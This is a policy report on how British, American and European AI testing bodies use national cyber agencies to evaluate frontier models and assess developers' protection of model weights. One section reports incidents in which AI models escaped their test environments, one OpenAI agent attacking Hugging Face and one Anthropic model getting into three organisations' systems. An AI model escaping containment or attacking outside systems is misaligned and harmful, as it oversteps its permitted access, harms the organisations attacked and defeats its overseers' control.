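AISI tests models before release under voluntary agreements with developers, most of which are American. This arrangement became unreliable in autumn 2026. In September, AISI published a letter saying Anthropic had made clear that no organisation outside the United States had access to its Mythos 5.1 model. Press reports the same month claimed that the White House had asked both OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from British testers until an American review was complete.

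The extent of the interruption is uncertain. Infosecurity Magazine says the Trump administration had blocked access for testing bodies outside the United States, but The Indian Express notes that British ministers never confirmed a loss of access beyond the case in the letter. AISI published new results on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on 28 September, so its work on American models hadn't stopped completely, although it may have run those tests earlier.

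In the same October speech, Narayan announced AISI was evaluating the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. He didn't list them all, so it isn't clear whether Mythos 5.1 was among them. Asked about access, he said a country relying on someone else's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome". AISI's December results suggest it had regained close cooperation with at least one company, because it tested OpenAI's models without the safeguards on their public versions.

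More help from the NCSC could not have solved this problem. The agency can make a simulated network more realistic, but AISI still needs a model to test on it. Without early access, AISI can examine open-weight models, as it did with the Chinese model Kimi K3 in July 2026, or wait for an American company to release its model publicly. If it waits, its results come too late to influence the release, and the public version's safeguards may hide what the model can do.

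Assessing a developer's security would depend even more on permission, because the company would have to let foreign officials examine its defences from the inside. Some of those officials might come from an agency that also spies on foreign networks. An American developer could refuse without giving a reason, and if the September reports are accurate, the US government might ask it to refuse.

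## What do the NSA and CISA do for the US testing centre?

Through a standing taskforce, staff from the NSA, CISA and other agencies can help CAISI test models and comment on its work. AISI doesn't appear to have a similar formal channel for borrowing expertise. CAISI also has an advantage over AISI in getting early access to models, because most of the leading developers are American.

Almost all the publicly known help that the NSA and CISA give CAISI is with capability testing. The NSA also helps AI companies defend themselves against foreign spies, but it seems to work with the companies directly rather than through CAISI. CISA has played a smaller part, and in spring 2026 it lacked access to an AI model that the NSA and CAISI already had.

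### The NSA security centre

General Paul Nakasone, then the NSA's director, announced the NSA security centre on 28 September 2023. According to SecurityWeek, an NSA study had just identified protecting AI models from theft and sabotage as a major national security challenge. *AI Security Center to open at National Security Agency* (Clark, 2023), an article from the defence department's news service, reports that Nakasone wanted to keep foreign actors from stealing American AI. Theft was therefore among the centre's concerns from the start, whereas the British government left it out when it listed the risks AISI would study.

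Breaking Defense reports that Nakasone placed the centre inside the NSA's Cybersecurity Collaboration Center because he considered AI security "principally a cybersecurity responsibility". The Collaboration Center already shared information about foreign hackers with private companies and worked with them on countermeasures, so the new centre could build on those relationships. It also brought together AI security work that the NSA had done in separate places.

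Nakasone said in MeriTalk's *NSA Launching New AI Security Center* that the centre's mission is to use foreign intelligence to develop good practice, evaluation methods and ways of managing risk for AI security. Tahira Mammen, the centre's acting chief in 2024, told Federal News Network that it combines NSA intelligence on what foreign adversaries want to do to American AI systems with what it learns from the companies that build those systems. She said its researchers then look for ways to detect and counter the attacks.

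Mammen said the NSA's centre focuses on the owners of national security systems, such as networks that carry classified information, and on the defence industrial base. The latter consists of the companies that supply the armed forces, many of them small. CAISI belongs to neither group, and an AI developer belongs only if it does defence work. However, the NSA also lists "other government partners" among those the centre works with, which could include CAISI.

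The centre's first guidance, in April 2024, was for organisations that install AI systems made by others. It included advice on controlling access to the model weights and on using hardware security modules, which protect encryption keys and other secrets. Mammen pointed out that anyone running an AI system could use this advice. In May 2025, the NSA released joint guidance on protecting the data used to train and run AI.

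There is little independent evidence of how well the centre works. In *AI Security Center Keeps DOD at Cusp of Rapidly Emerging Technology*, Clark reports that an NSA director claimed it was "paying dividends", but the director was judging the agency's own work and its benefits to the defence department.

CAISI also has to compete for the NSA security centre's specialists. In spring 2026, General Joshua Rudd, who leads both the NSA and the military's Cyber Command, set up a task force to put commercial AI models on highly classified networks. The Decoder's *US Cyber Command races to deploy AI on top-secret networks*, citing Politico, reports that the centre would supply most of the task force's technical expertise. Mammen had said two years earlier that AI security experts were hard to find.

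### The TRAINS Taskforce

The NSA and CISA work with CAISI mainly through the Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) Taskforce, which grew out of an October 2024 presidential memorandum on AI and national security. The memorandum required the US AI Safety Institute, as CAISI was then called, to run voluntary, unclassified tests of whether frontier models could help with cyberattacks or with biological and chemical weapons, according to the American Institute of Physics. The memorandum gave the Department of Energy the same job for nuclear risks.

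The institute knew how to test models but needed other agencies' knowledge of these dangers. On 20 November 2024, it announced the taskforce, with itself as chair. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* lists the founding members:

- the NSA and the chief AI office, both from the defence department
- the energy department, with ten national laboratories
- CISA and its parent department, Homeland Security
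- the National Institutes of Health

Each member agreed to lend expertise, technical infrastructure and other resources. Some tests need secure rooms and computers that a civilian standards agency may not have. Together, the members were to develop new tests, assess national security risks and take part in red-team exercises, in which specialists try to make a model do something dangerous. For a hacking test, the NSA could advise on how foreign intelligence services break into networks, and CISA on how American power or water companies protect theirs.

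By May 2026, the taskforce had participants from more than ten agencies. It is hard to tell how much it had grown, because the summary of NIST's original announcement named six participants, but counting each national laboratory separately would have brought the total to well over ten. NIST hasn't named the newer members.

NIST's page about the taskforce, updated in May 2026, lists no reports, tests or risk assessments by its members. Some of their work may have gone into evaluations that CAISI published under its own name, and much of it could be secret. NIST also hasn't said how many people take part or how much time they spend on it.

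No NSA or CISA employee seems to have been publicly named as on secondment to CAISI. The NSA has good reasons not to name its staff, so there may be undisclosed secondments, but there is no public evidence that the taskforce has led to any.

CAISI also has its own team of cyber specialists. According to a NIST job notice, they work closely with the national security community and measure how well models can attack networks. NIST was recruiting for the team under a special authority for occupations with a severe shortage of candidates. If CAISI can fill these posts, it will already have people with ordinary hacking skills, so the NSA's most valuable contribution would probably be its secret knowledge of foreign attackers.

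### Testing agreements with five developers

Borrowed experts can test a model only if a company provides it. CAISI's predecessor announced agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI*. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI joined them on 5 May 2026. By then, CAISI had renegotiated the two older agreements to fit the Trump administration's priorities.

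Under these agreements, CAISI can test models before their public release, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. A company that learns early about a dangerous capability can strengthen its safeguards or delay the release. CAISI can also test models after release and do research with the companies.

Developers often give CAISI versions of their models with some or all of the safeguards removed, so that refusals don't hide what a model can do. Testing these versions also gives a better idea of what a thief could do with stolen weights, because a thief could retrain the model to stop refusing.

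The agreements allow testing in classified settings. An NSA specialist could, for example, base a test on a method that a foreign intelligence service is using but doesn't know the NSA has discovered. In an ordinary laboratory, the specialist would have to leave that method out. But because the tests are classified, the developer's engineers may not be able to learn why their model passed or failed unless they have clearances too.

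CAISI's responsibility covers less than the agreements do. According to NIST, it leads unclassified evaluations of AI capabilities that may threaten national security. An executive order of June 2026 has since given the NSA a central role in classified evaluations.

NIST says that evaluators from across government may take part in CAISI's tests and regularly give feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce. This is the clearest official statement that other agencies' experts help with CAISI's testing. But NIST hasn't said which agencies took part in any particular test, so the NSA might have helped with most of them or with very few.

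#### The NSA's own access to models

The NSA can also get models without CAISI. Axios' *How Cyber Command is building its AI cyber war playbook* (2026) reports that in April 2026 the NSA and CAISI both had Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic was withholding from the public because of its hacking abilities. Defense One's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (2026) cites a New York Times report, based on current and former officials, that the NSA used versions of Mythos to test the defences of American military networks and to see how well the model could find weaknesses in Chinese, Russian, North Korean and Iranian ones.

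In August 2026, the NSA's deputy director, Tim Kosiba, said the agency wanted "access to all the models" and that many conversations with frontier companies were under way. He didn't name the companies or say what kind of access he meant. Defense One points out that the NSA could use a model through the company's own service, install it on government computers, or receive it for security testing. Only some of these arrangements would help CAISSI.

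The NSA's experience using models could make its staff better evaluators, because they know which abilities matter in a real operation. But the agency also wants capable models for its own work, so its interests can differ from those of an institute set up to measure risks. In May 2026, spy agencies and the Commerce Department disagreed about who should evaluate models, according to a Washington Post report described in Nextgov/FCW's *Anticipated executive order could give NSA a role* (2026).

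The NSA's access to models isn't guaranteed either. Parts of the agency temporarily lost access to Mythos 5 during a dispute between Anthropic and the Trump administration over export controls. The Pentagon, to which the NSA belongs, has also been in a legal dispute with Anthropic over limits on military use of its models. A company in such a dispute may find it easier to give a model to CAISSI, a civilian body, but it would have to accept that NSA staff might join the test.

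### How much of the testing is public

NIST says that CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by 5 May 2026, some of them on advanced models that were still unreleased. Later press reports, such as The Decoder's *US government now has pre-release access to AI models*, repeat the figure without checking it independently. NIST's announcement doesn't list the models or explain what counts as one evaluation, so the figure could refer to brief tests of the same few models or to full investigations, which would take much more work.

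Only a small share of the results seems to be public. The *CAISI Letter* (2026) from Senator Budd's office cites two published evaluations, one of several DeepSeek models in September 2025 and one of DeepSeek V4 Pro in May 2026. CAISI later assessed GLM-5.2, which came out after NIST gave its count. Other reports may be public, but it would take many more to reach even half of the 40 that NIST counted.

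All three evaluations concern Chinese models, so they reveal little about what the agreements with American companies have produced. A developer might refuse to hand over an unreleased model if it expected CAISI to publish the model's weaknesses. Secrecy may therefore be one condition of early access, but it also prevents outsiders from checking CAISI's methods.

In a June 2026 letter, Senator Ted Budd asked the White House to let CAISI publish its findings where possible and work with the NSA, whose expertise he called critical. He was responding to reports that CAISI had been told to stop publishing. His request suggests that he didn't take cooperation between CAISI and the NSA for granted, but it doesn't show that anyone had stopped it.

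The NSA's contribution is harder to judge than the NCSC's to AISI. AISI disclosed the NCSC's role in reviewing Zero Energy, along with the test's results and flaws. There seems to be no comparable American account linking the NSA's advice to a particular test.

### Help for developers against theft

The NSA has done more to help companies protect themselves. Kristina Walter, then head of its Cybersecurity Collaboration Center, told The Washington Times (2024) that her team was forming a few partnerships with leading AI companies. The NSA would tell them what it knew about states attacking or misusing AI systems, so that the companies could disrupt this activity. She also planned to publish warnings with the companies, but wouldn't name them.

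An AI company might worry about working this closely with an agency that also spies. Walter said that the Collaboration Center's work with companies had no role in American offensive operations and that partners could do what they wanted with the information. Outsiders would find the agency's assurances hard to verify.

Another NSA official, Jami Wise, gave an example of what such a partnership can do. The NSA knew that foreign hackers were targeting a capability offered by one of the Collaboration Center's partners. It bought one of the devices involved for its experts to examine, while working with four companies to reduce the threat.

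The NSA could do the same for a device that an AI developer uses to protect its weights. The developer would get a warning based on intelligence without letting officials into its data centre. But only a developer security assessment would show whether the developer had set up the device correctly, or whether an employee could copy the weights by another route.

CAISI has a reason to take an interest in this too. NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* says that President Trump's AI Action Plan assigned CAISI to work with developers to protect the private sector from AI security risks, including malicious hackers. In a March presentation, NIST (2026) listed "Protect U.S. AI from adversaries" among CAISI's areas of focus. CAISI could pursue that aim by asking a developer to let a team of CAISI staff and NSA specialists examine the company's defences.

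Neither CAISI nor the NSA seems to have published an assessment of a developer's own security. When NIST announced the latest agreements, it described tests of models and research on AI security, but no inspections of companies. The NSA may have privately advised its partners about their defences, but advising a company that asks for help is different from checking its security and reporting the result to a body that oversees it.

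### CISA's smaller part

CISA was a founding member of the TRAINS Taskforce, but NIST hasn't described any specific contributions by CISA. Because CISA works with infrastructure operators, its staff could, for example, tell CAISI whether a model's attack on a simulated water company would probably work on a real one.

Axios' *Trump hobbled top cyber agency just as AI learned to hack* (2026) suggests that CISA had little influence on the government's response to the new models in spring 2026. CISA didn't get initial access to Mythos when other agencies did, and hadn't replaced its chief AI officer, who left in 2025. One source said CISA's acting director, Nick Andersen, had joined early White House calls about the models but hadn't had much influence, and an industry source gave a similar account of the agency's role.

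Most of these sources were anonymous, and CISA didn't respond to Axios, so the account is one-sided. CISA staff might also have worked with Mythos on a CAISI test. But because their own agency didn't have the model, they couldn't run their own experiments, which would have made it harder for them to suggest useful tests to CAISI.

CISA has a clearer role in handling the software flaws that AI models find. In July, the White House (2026) announced Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse that receives reports of flaws and coordinates repairs. CISA and the Treasury are among the bodies behind it. Faster repairs would make capable models less dangerous, but this work is separate from CAISSI's measurements of what models can do.

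That autumn, CISA was also missing from public discussion of a new White House AI task force, and was "nowhere to be seen" in the project, according to *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges* (Geller, 2026). Four weeks later, experts warned that the group could struggle to work with infrastructure operators without CISA, according to *As the White House touts its AI task force* (Geller, 2026). However, CISA was still working with CAISSI and the NSA security centre. On 16 October 2026, the three published voluntary guidance on managing incidents during AI training and testing, according to The Vanguard USA.

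## How do European AI bodies draw on ENISA, ANSSI and BSI?

Unlike AISI and CAISSI, the AI Office can order a developer to explain how it protects its model weights, and can fine a developer that doesn't answer. It asked some leading developers about this in August 2026. It is less clear how much Europe's cyber agencies help the Office judge the answers. ENISA supports the Commission on cybersecurity and has tested two American models, while ANSSI and the BSI have their clearest AI roles inside France and Germany.

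### The duty to protect a model

The AI Act's strictest rules for models apply to those with "systemic risk", meaning models capable enough to cause serious harm across the EU. The Act presumes that a model poses this risk if its training took more than 10^25 calculations. Article 55 requires the companies that provide these models to test them, reduce the risks, report serious incidents, and ensure adequate cybersecurity for the models and their physical infrastructure.

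The Act's cybersecurity duty covers theft. The preamble mentions stolen and leaked models, and suggests that companies secure their weights, algorithms, servers and data. But the duty calls for "adequate" protection, and an assessor can't tell from that word which attackers a company has to stop.

The voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice gives more detail, and signatories can use it to show that they comply with the Act. According to ASIS International, an association of security professionals, the code requires them to protect a model against theft and unauthorised access or release throughout its life. The measures include multifactor authentication and limits on sharing devices and accounts. The code also covers disloyal insiders and physical security.

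Each signatory also sets its own security goal, which lists the attackers its defences should stop. It must include insiders, non-state outsiders and any others the company expects. A frontier developer would find it hard to argue that it doesn't expect foreign spies, but it could still underestimate them, and the AI Office would need to know what those spies can do in order to object. ANSSI and the BSI, which investigate state attacks on French and German networks, could supply some of that knowledge.

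### What the AI Office can demand to see

The AI Office would normally start by requesting documents and information under Article 91 of the Act. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* explains that these requests are legally binding. Each request must state its purpose, set a deadline and warn the company that it could be fined for an incorrect, incomplete or misleading answer.

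If the answers aren't enough to judge whether the company complies, the AI Office can evaluate the model itself under Article 92. It can also evaluate a model to investigate a systemic risk, particularly after a warning from the Act's scientific panel. In both cases, it must first consult the AI Board, which brings together the member states.

The rules for these evaluations became much more specific in July 2026. Under *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), the European Commission can ask for access to the source code, the weights and the infrastructure that hosts the model. It can ask for everything the company's own employees can reach. This would be a large improvement, since Brundage and colleagues found that most outside assessors have had only an ordinary customer's access.

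It is less certain that the AI Office could use these powers for a full developer security assessment. One argument that it could is that Article 92 allows it to check whether a company meets its obligations, which include protecting the model. With access to the hosting infrastructure, the Office could find out which programs can read the weights, how fast data can leave, and whether an administrator could copy the weights unnoticed.

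Article 92 lets the AI Office evaluate models, and the access has to suit the purpose of the evaluation. The regulation's list of kinds of access doesn't mention staff interviews, building searches or trial break-ins. A developer could argue that a red team attacking its corporate network was no longer evaluating a model. The AI Office could therefore probably examine much of the system around the weights, but might need the company's consent to test it as an intruder would.

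The regulation also lets the Commission require a developer to switch off logs that would record what the evaluators do, where this is necessary to keep the evaluation confidential and reliable. This stops the developer from learning which tests its model faces, but it could also make the developer less secure during the evaluation. Security teams use the same kind of log to notice theft, and an intruder who took over an evaluator's account could take advantage of the missing records. A cyber specialist could help the AI Office hide its test questions while still allowing the developer to detect a large transfer of data.

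### Experts the Commission can appoint

The Commission can use its own staff for an evaluation or appoint independent experts through a public call for candidates. It can keep a list of these experts for later use. It can also appoint members of the scientific panel directly, or buy the work through public procurement.

Under the July regulation, the Commission must consider whether an expert shares owners, managers, staff or resources with an AI company, and whether the two had a contract in at least the previous 12 months. It also checks that the expert can keep sensitive information secure. The company under evaluation can object to an expert, but the Commission decides.

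These checks cover ties to AI companies rather than to governments, so they wouldn't by themselves exclude an ANSSI or BSI official. They could be a problem for a cyber agency that had recently done contract work for the developer. The official's own agency would also have to agree, and it might not want its specialist to sign a confidentiality undertaking that prevented them from reporting a serious flaw to it.

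The scientific panel is the most readily available group. According to the European Commission, its 60 independent members warn the AI Office about systemic risks and advise on how to classify and evaluate models. A formal warning from the panel can lead to an evaluation.

The AI Act's scientific panel is better suited to testing capabilities than to judging defences against spies. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 68 Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* reproduces the Act's selection rule, which requires up-to-date scientific or technical expertise in AI. Some members may also know network security well, but the rule doesn't require anyone to have investigated a state attack. Members must also act independently and can't take instructions, so a specialist from a cyber agency would join as an individual and couldn't promise the agency's help.

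### The first questions about model theft

The Commission gained its enforcement powers over general-purpose models on 2 August 2026 and first used them later that month, when it asked developers to detail their security practices. In Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, Henna Virkkunen, the technology commissioner, said the Commission wanted to know that developers had good cybersecurity and physical protection for their models, and above all how they prevented people or AI from stealing them.

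This is the clearest public case of an AI body using legal powers to ask about developer security. It goes beyond the voluntary arrangements in Britain and the United States.

The requests also covered how much access developers give to outside evaluators, what they do with outsiders' safety recommendations, and how they monitor the use of released models. Virkkunen wouldn't name the recipients, but confirmed that they included developers of some of the most advanced models. The Commission didn't write to every provider, because it had already been in close contact with some of them.

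The number of developers that had to answer these questions about their security isn't public. The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026) reports that more than 30 companies received requests, but Euractiv and Mondaq describe two separate sets of requests and connect that figure with the set about copyright and training data.

A written answer is also not enough for an assessment, because the company's staff may not follow the rules it describes. The AI Office can ask for evidence, such as the results of the company's own red-team tests, but someone has to judge whether those tests were demanding enough. The Office's technical staff with cybersecurity backgrounds can do part of this. Euractiv's report doesn't mention ENISA or any national agency helping to write the questions or read the answers.

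#### OpenAI and Anthropic

In October, attention turned to OpenAI and Anthropic, whose models had attacked outsiders that summer. Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) treated the cases as the first test of the Act's enforcement. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) relays that the AI Office had sent requests to both companies after deciding that the documents they had volunteered were insufficient. An OpenAI agent had attacked Hugging Face, and an Anthropic model had got into three organisations' systems. It isn't clear whether the AI Office's requests were among those from August or were new.

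In these incidents a model escaped its test environment, which is a different security problem from theft, but the evidence can overlap. To explain how an agent got out, a company has to describe its network boundaries, its monitoring and who could have intervened. An assessor would want the same information when examining how someone could steal the model's weights.

The companies may dispute whether the Act applies at all. Constantin (2026, *'AI must remain under human direction'*) reports that lawyers contest its reach. Four members of the European Parliament, including Brando Benifei, who led negotiations on the Act, warned that current rules don't cover research, testing or development. Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier rejected this, saying the Commission could act from the testing phase onwards if a provider's loss of control affected the EU's internal market (The New Indian Express,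 *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?*).

The outcome also matters for protecting model weights, because a thief such as a foreign state may prefer a developer's newest model, which may not have been released yet. If the Act covered only models already on the European market, the AI Office would have a weaker basis for asking how the company guards that model. Regnier's argument depends on a loss of control with effects in Europe, and it isn't obvious that an unnoticed theft from an American data centre would qualify.

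### ENISA's support for the Commission

After news about Anthropic's Mythos model, Piotr Müller, a Polish member of the European Parliament, asked whether the EU had enough technical capacity to enforce its rules on advanced models. According to Pisonero Hernández in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*, Virkkunen replied in 2026 that ENISA supports the Commission's directorate for communications networks, content and technology (DG CONNECT) and the directorate's cybersecurity unit.

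The AI Office is also part of DG CONNECT, so some of this support may reach it. But the cybersecurity unit has its own work, including on laws about the security of products and critical infrastructure. The published summary doesn't show how many ENISA staff help, whether any of them are based at the AI Office, or whether they have ever looked at a developer's defences.

In July 2026, ENISA also issued its first recommendations on cybersecurity in what it called the frontier AI era (ENISA, 2026). It wanted to help national authorities, EU policymakers, defenders and service providers prepare for attacks that move at machine speed. The recommendations resemble the NCSC's advice to British organisations.

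#### Five months to get a model

ENISA's most visible contribution has been testing models, but it had to wait a long time for access to Anthropic's Mythos. Anthropic introduced the model in April 2026 and gave it to about 40 selected organisations. AISI was the only one outside the United States, according to Info.sk's *Anthropic ponúkol EÚ prístup k svojmu obávanému AI modelu Mythos*. In May, OpenAI offered the Commission access to its own cybersecurity model. iTnews' *EU says OpenAI offers to open access to cyber security model* reports that the Commission had by then met Anthropic four or five times without discussing access.

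In late May, after a meeting in San Francisco, Anthropic offered to give access to ENISA rather than to the AI Office. The Commission confirmed the offer on 1 June, but the two sides still had to agree on the terms. Info.sk reports that one sensitive question was what access Anthropic would get to EU systems in return.

The US government then made the negotiations harder. In June, Anthropic cut off access to two powerful models to comply with a US national security order, according to The Star's *EU tech chief says Europe 'not a security risk'* (2026). Virkkunen responded that Europe was a trusted partner and that the two sides needed to cooperate on such models. The US government later eased the restrictions, but foreign institutions were still unsure whether they could use Mythos.

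On 10 September, the Commission confirmed that ENISA had access to Mythos 5 and was testing it. Business Standard's *Anthropic gives EU access to Mythos months after model's release* (2026) calls this only a partial success because ENISA didn't get the newer Mythos 5.1. By then, ENISA was also testing OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, according to BDM's *Après cinq mois de négociations, l'UE accède enfin à Claude Mythos 5* (2026).

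ENISA's tests could help the AI Office understand what these models can do. The Commission didn't explain in its announcement what ENISA was looking for, whether it had versions without safeguards, or whether the AI Office would see the results. ENISA also wouldn't learn from testing Mythos how well Anthropic protects the model's weights.

The long wait also raises the question of how much the AI Office's powers can achieve when another government objects. Virkkunen had told Müller that companies would have to provide access where necessary once the powers took effect in August. ENISA got Mythos 5 a few weeks later, but the Commission credited "constructive engagement" with Anthropic rather than a legal order. In an AFP report carried by The New Indian Express, an anonymous EU official admitted that a similar delay could happen again.

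The AI Office may not have had a clear right to demand access to Mythos 5.1. Anthropic had told AISI that no organisation outside the United States had the model, so the company could argue that it had never put it on the European market. Even with a clear right, the Commission could fine a company but couldn't lift an American export restriction. A developer facing both would probably obey its own government and contest the fine.

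### The evaluation capacity planned for 2027

On 7 July 2026, the European Commission announced that it wanted Europe to have more evaluators of its own. Most leading outside evaluators of unreleased models are based elsewhere, according to its *Action Plan on Cybersecurity and Artificial Intelligence* (2026). In the plan, the Commission promises a new "EU evaluation capacity" for AI models, which must cover cybersecurity. It expects this capacity to be operational in 2027, according to *Commission presents EU Action Plan on Cybersecurity and Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

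The Commission will issue a call to create the capacity, but the plan doesn't say who will run it or whether a public body, a university, a company or a group of them could win. The plan does say that the capacity should build on the evaluation skills emerging in the member states, so France's AI institute could be an obvious candidate or partner.

The new capacity would not be a regulator either. The Code of Practice requires signatories to use qualified outside evaluators for their models and to send any resulting reports to the AI Office. The Commission wants to offer them a European evaluator. This would help the AI Office indirectly, because it would receive reports from people it had reason to trust. But a company might still prefer an American evaluator it already knows, especially if US export rules made it difficult to share an unreleased model with a European one.

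#### Whether it covers developer security

The new evaluators will examine what models can do and how well developers' measures reduce the risks. The action plan doesn't explicitly include checks on whether someone could steal a model's weights.

A broad reading would include such checks. The plan refers to developers' "mitigation measures", and the Code of Practice treats protection against theft as one way to reduce systemic risk. A thief can also remove a stolen model's safeguards, so an evaluator who ignored theft could overstate how safe the model was.

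The rest of the plan suggests a narrower aim, since its examples concern the misuse of models for cyberattacks or in biology, and early warnings about new capabilities. Assessing developers' security also requires different specialists, and bidders will have little reason to hire them unless the Commission's call asks for such assessments.

#### ENISA's separate testing platform

ENISA will run a testing platform with the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's scientific service. The action plan states no role for ENISA in the evaluation capacity. The Commission designed the platform and the evaluation capacity for different purposes, despite their similar names.

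| | EU evaluation capacity | Secure testing platform |
|---|---|---|
| Who runs it | Whoever wins the Commission's call | ENISA and the Joint Research Centre |
| When it is due | 2027 | Last quarter of 2026 |
| What it tests | A model's risks and the developer's measures against them | How useful a model is to people defending networks |
| Who benefits most | Model developers and the AI Office | Public authorities and operators of critical infrastructure |
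| Part in enforcing the AI Act | Supplies evaluations that help developers comply | None intended |

A hospital operator could use the platform to test whether a model can detect an intrusion in a simulated hospital network. The operator would arrange its own access to the model, pay its own costs and choose its own methods. ENISA would decide who may use the platform and combine the results.

The Commission argues that this work needs different skills and resources from an evaluation under the AI Act. That is true of the final judgement, but separating the two could waste expertise. ENISA will learn how models behave in realistic networks, which helps in deciding whether their hacking abilities are dangerous. AISI used the NCSC's advice on Zero Energy for this purpose. The plan has no procedure for sending the platform's results to the AI Office, although the Commission could easily add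 one.

ENISA is also helping the Commission write guidance on how developers should give European organisations access to models with advanced hacking abilities. The guidance is due in the last quarter of 2026 and will include plans for what to do if a company or a foreign government withdraws access. It won't create new obligations for developers. Such guidance might have shortened the talks over Mythos by settling the criteria in advance, but it couldn't have prevented the American order.

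Another part of the plan comes closer to protecting developers. The Commission wants ENISA to explore how it could help AI companies share information about threats. A developer that learned which hackers had attacked another AI company could check its own network for signs of them. This would resemble the NSA's partnerships with companies. But ENISA doesn't collect foreign intelligence, so it would have to rely on what companies and member states told it.

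Euronews (2026) reported that critics saw the plan as a typical EU response that produced paperwork instead of solving difficult problems. The criticism is fair for the evaluation capacity, which in July had no operator, staff or methods. The Commission had at least identified a real shortage and set a date by which outsiders could check whether anything had changed.

### ANSSI's place in the French AI institute

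France launched its National Institute for AI Evaluation and Security, INESIA, on 31 January 2025. According to LNE (2025), the institute brings together four existing bodies:

- ANSSI, the cyber agency
- Inria, the national research institute for digital science
- LNE, a laboratory that specialises in measurement and testing
- PEReN, a government team with expertise in regulating digital services

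The government didn't create a new legal entity for INESIA, so it is more like a standing taskforce than like AISI, which has its own director and staff within a department. ANSSI's specialists can contribute without leaving their agency or losing access to its information. But INESIA depends on what each member is willing to provide, and ANSSI can still call its specialists back to deal with an attack on a French ministry.

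The economy ministry's Directorate General for Enterprise leads INESIA, the French AI institute, jointly with the General Secretariat for Defence and National Security, which works for the prime minister. ANSSI, the French cyber agency, is part of the General Secretariat, so its parent organisation helps direct the institute, whereas AISI and CAISSI have to ask other parts of government for cyber expertise.

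This should make it easier to settle disputes over priorities. If INESIA needed an ANSSI specialist for a month, the General Secretariat could weigh that request against ANSSI's other work and decide. But it could also side with ANSSI every time, and an institute without its own staff could do little about it.

LNE lists three missions for INESIA: evaluating the reliability and performance of AI models, securing advanced models, and supporting regulation. The first is mainly capability testing. For the second, LNE doesn't explain whether "securing" a model means protecting its weights or making it harder to trick or misuse. The missions don't commit INESIA to particular tests or to a date for publishing results.

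The institute's members had relevant experience before they joined. LNE says it has carried out more than 1,500 evaluations of AI systems, in fields such as language processing, image processing and robotics. Most of that work predates INESIA, so it is evidence of what LNE can bring but shouldn't count as the institute's output. In an early contribution to international testing, France provided a collection of data for cybersecurity evaluations to a joint model-testing exercise led by Singapore, Japan and the United Kingdom.

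France would be a sensible place to try a developer security assessment, because the AI company Mistral is based there. ANSSI's specialists could visit Mistral's offices, interview its staff in their own language and discuss French threat intelligence with any employees who had clearance. INESIA has no power to order such a visit, so Mistral would have to agree. It might do so to win government customers, or to have evidence ready if the AI Office asked how it protects its weights.

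### The BSI and Germany's AI regulator

The BSI's position depends on how the AI Act divides enforcement between Brussels and the member states. According to Jugel's *The EU AI Act and cybersecurity*, a presentation by an AI Office official, the AI Office enforces the rules for general-purpose models, and national market surveillance authorities enforce most of the rules for AI systems. AI systems are the products people use, such as software for choosing job applicants.

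The German government chose the Bundesnetzagentur, which regulates telecommunications, post and energy networks, as its main authority for AI systems. In its 2025 draft of the law implementing the AI Act, the government expected the Bundesnetzagentur to work with the BSI on cybersecurity questions. The cabinet approved a bill in February 2026, but it still had to go through parliament, which could change it.

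Under this arrangement, the BSI would advise a regulator but would not regulate AI itself. For example, if the Bundesnetzagentur were examining a system that helps control an electricity network, the BSI could explain how an attacker might feed the system false readings. The Act requires high-risk systems like this to resist manipulation, and the Bundesnetzagentur would decide whether the manufacturer had broken the law.

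This work would give the BSI useful experience of AI products, but it wouldn't involve checking whether OpenAI or Anthropic could protect their model weights. The AI Office is responsible for that, even if German companies use their models every day. The Bundesnetzagentur could pass on concerns, but it couldn't use its powers over AI systems to inspect an American model developer's research network.

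### How national experts could reach the AI Office

ANSSI and the BSI could still help the AI Office directly. The Commission's rules on seconded national experts allow the Office to borrow their staff, and the July regulation also lets it bring in outsiders for a single evaluation. A secondment would suit writing questions for developers and comparing their answers over a year or two.

The July action plan assigns ENISA to guidance, access to models and testing for defenders, and mentions the member states' cybersecurity specialists as a strength that Europe should use. It doesn't propose seconding any of them to the AI Office or asking an agency to review a frontier developer. Such arrangements may still exist privately, since agencies and companies would gain little from announcing them.

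Reviewing the answers to the August requests would be a good first job for such an expert. If several developers described their defences in different terms, an ANSSI or BSI specialist could work out which differences would matter in an attack by a state and suggest what evidence to request next. The AI Office would then have better grounds for deciding whether to accept a company's explanation or begin an evaluation.

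## What do the cyber agencies' legal mandates allow?

If an ANSSI or BSI specialist reviewed developers' answers for the AI Office, the Commission's rules would govern the specialist's work in Brussels. The agency's founding law would determine what help the agency could give and whether it could examine a developer itself.

All six agencies may advise another public body, but none may inspect a company simply because it develops frontier AI. The French and German agencies can inspect companies that their laws already cover for other reasons, such as running essential services. Otherwise, an agency needs the developer's consent.

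| Agency | May it advise another public body? | May it inspect a private AI developer? | Does it need consent? | May its findings support a penalty? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCHQ and the NCSC | Yes: Intelligence Services Act 1994, s. 3(1)(b) | Only by invitation | Yes | It can't fine anyone; s. 4(2)(a) limits what it may pass to others |
| NSA | Yes: Executive Order 12333, s. 2.6(c) | Only by invitation; its security powers cover national security systems (National Security Directive 42) | Yes | It can't fine anyone; another body would have to act |
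| CISA | Yes: 6 U.S.C. 659(c)(6) | Only on request: 6 U.S.C. 652(c)(5), 659(c)(6) and 659(f) | Yes | It can't fine a developer for weak security; 6 U.S.C. 681e restricts regulators' use of incident reports |
| ENISA | Yes: Regulation 2019/881, arts. 4 and 5 | Only by invitation | Yes | It can't fine anyone; the AI Office could use its advice |
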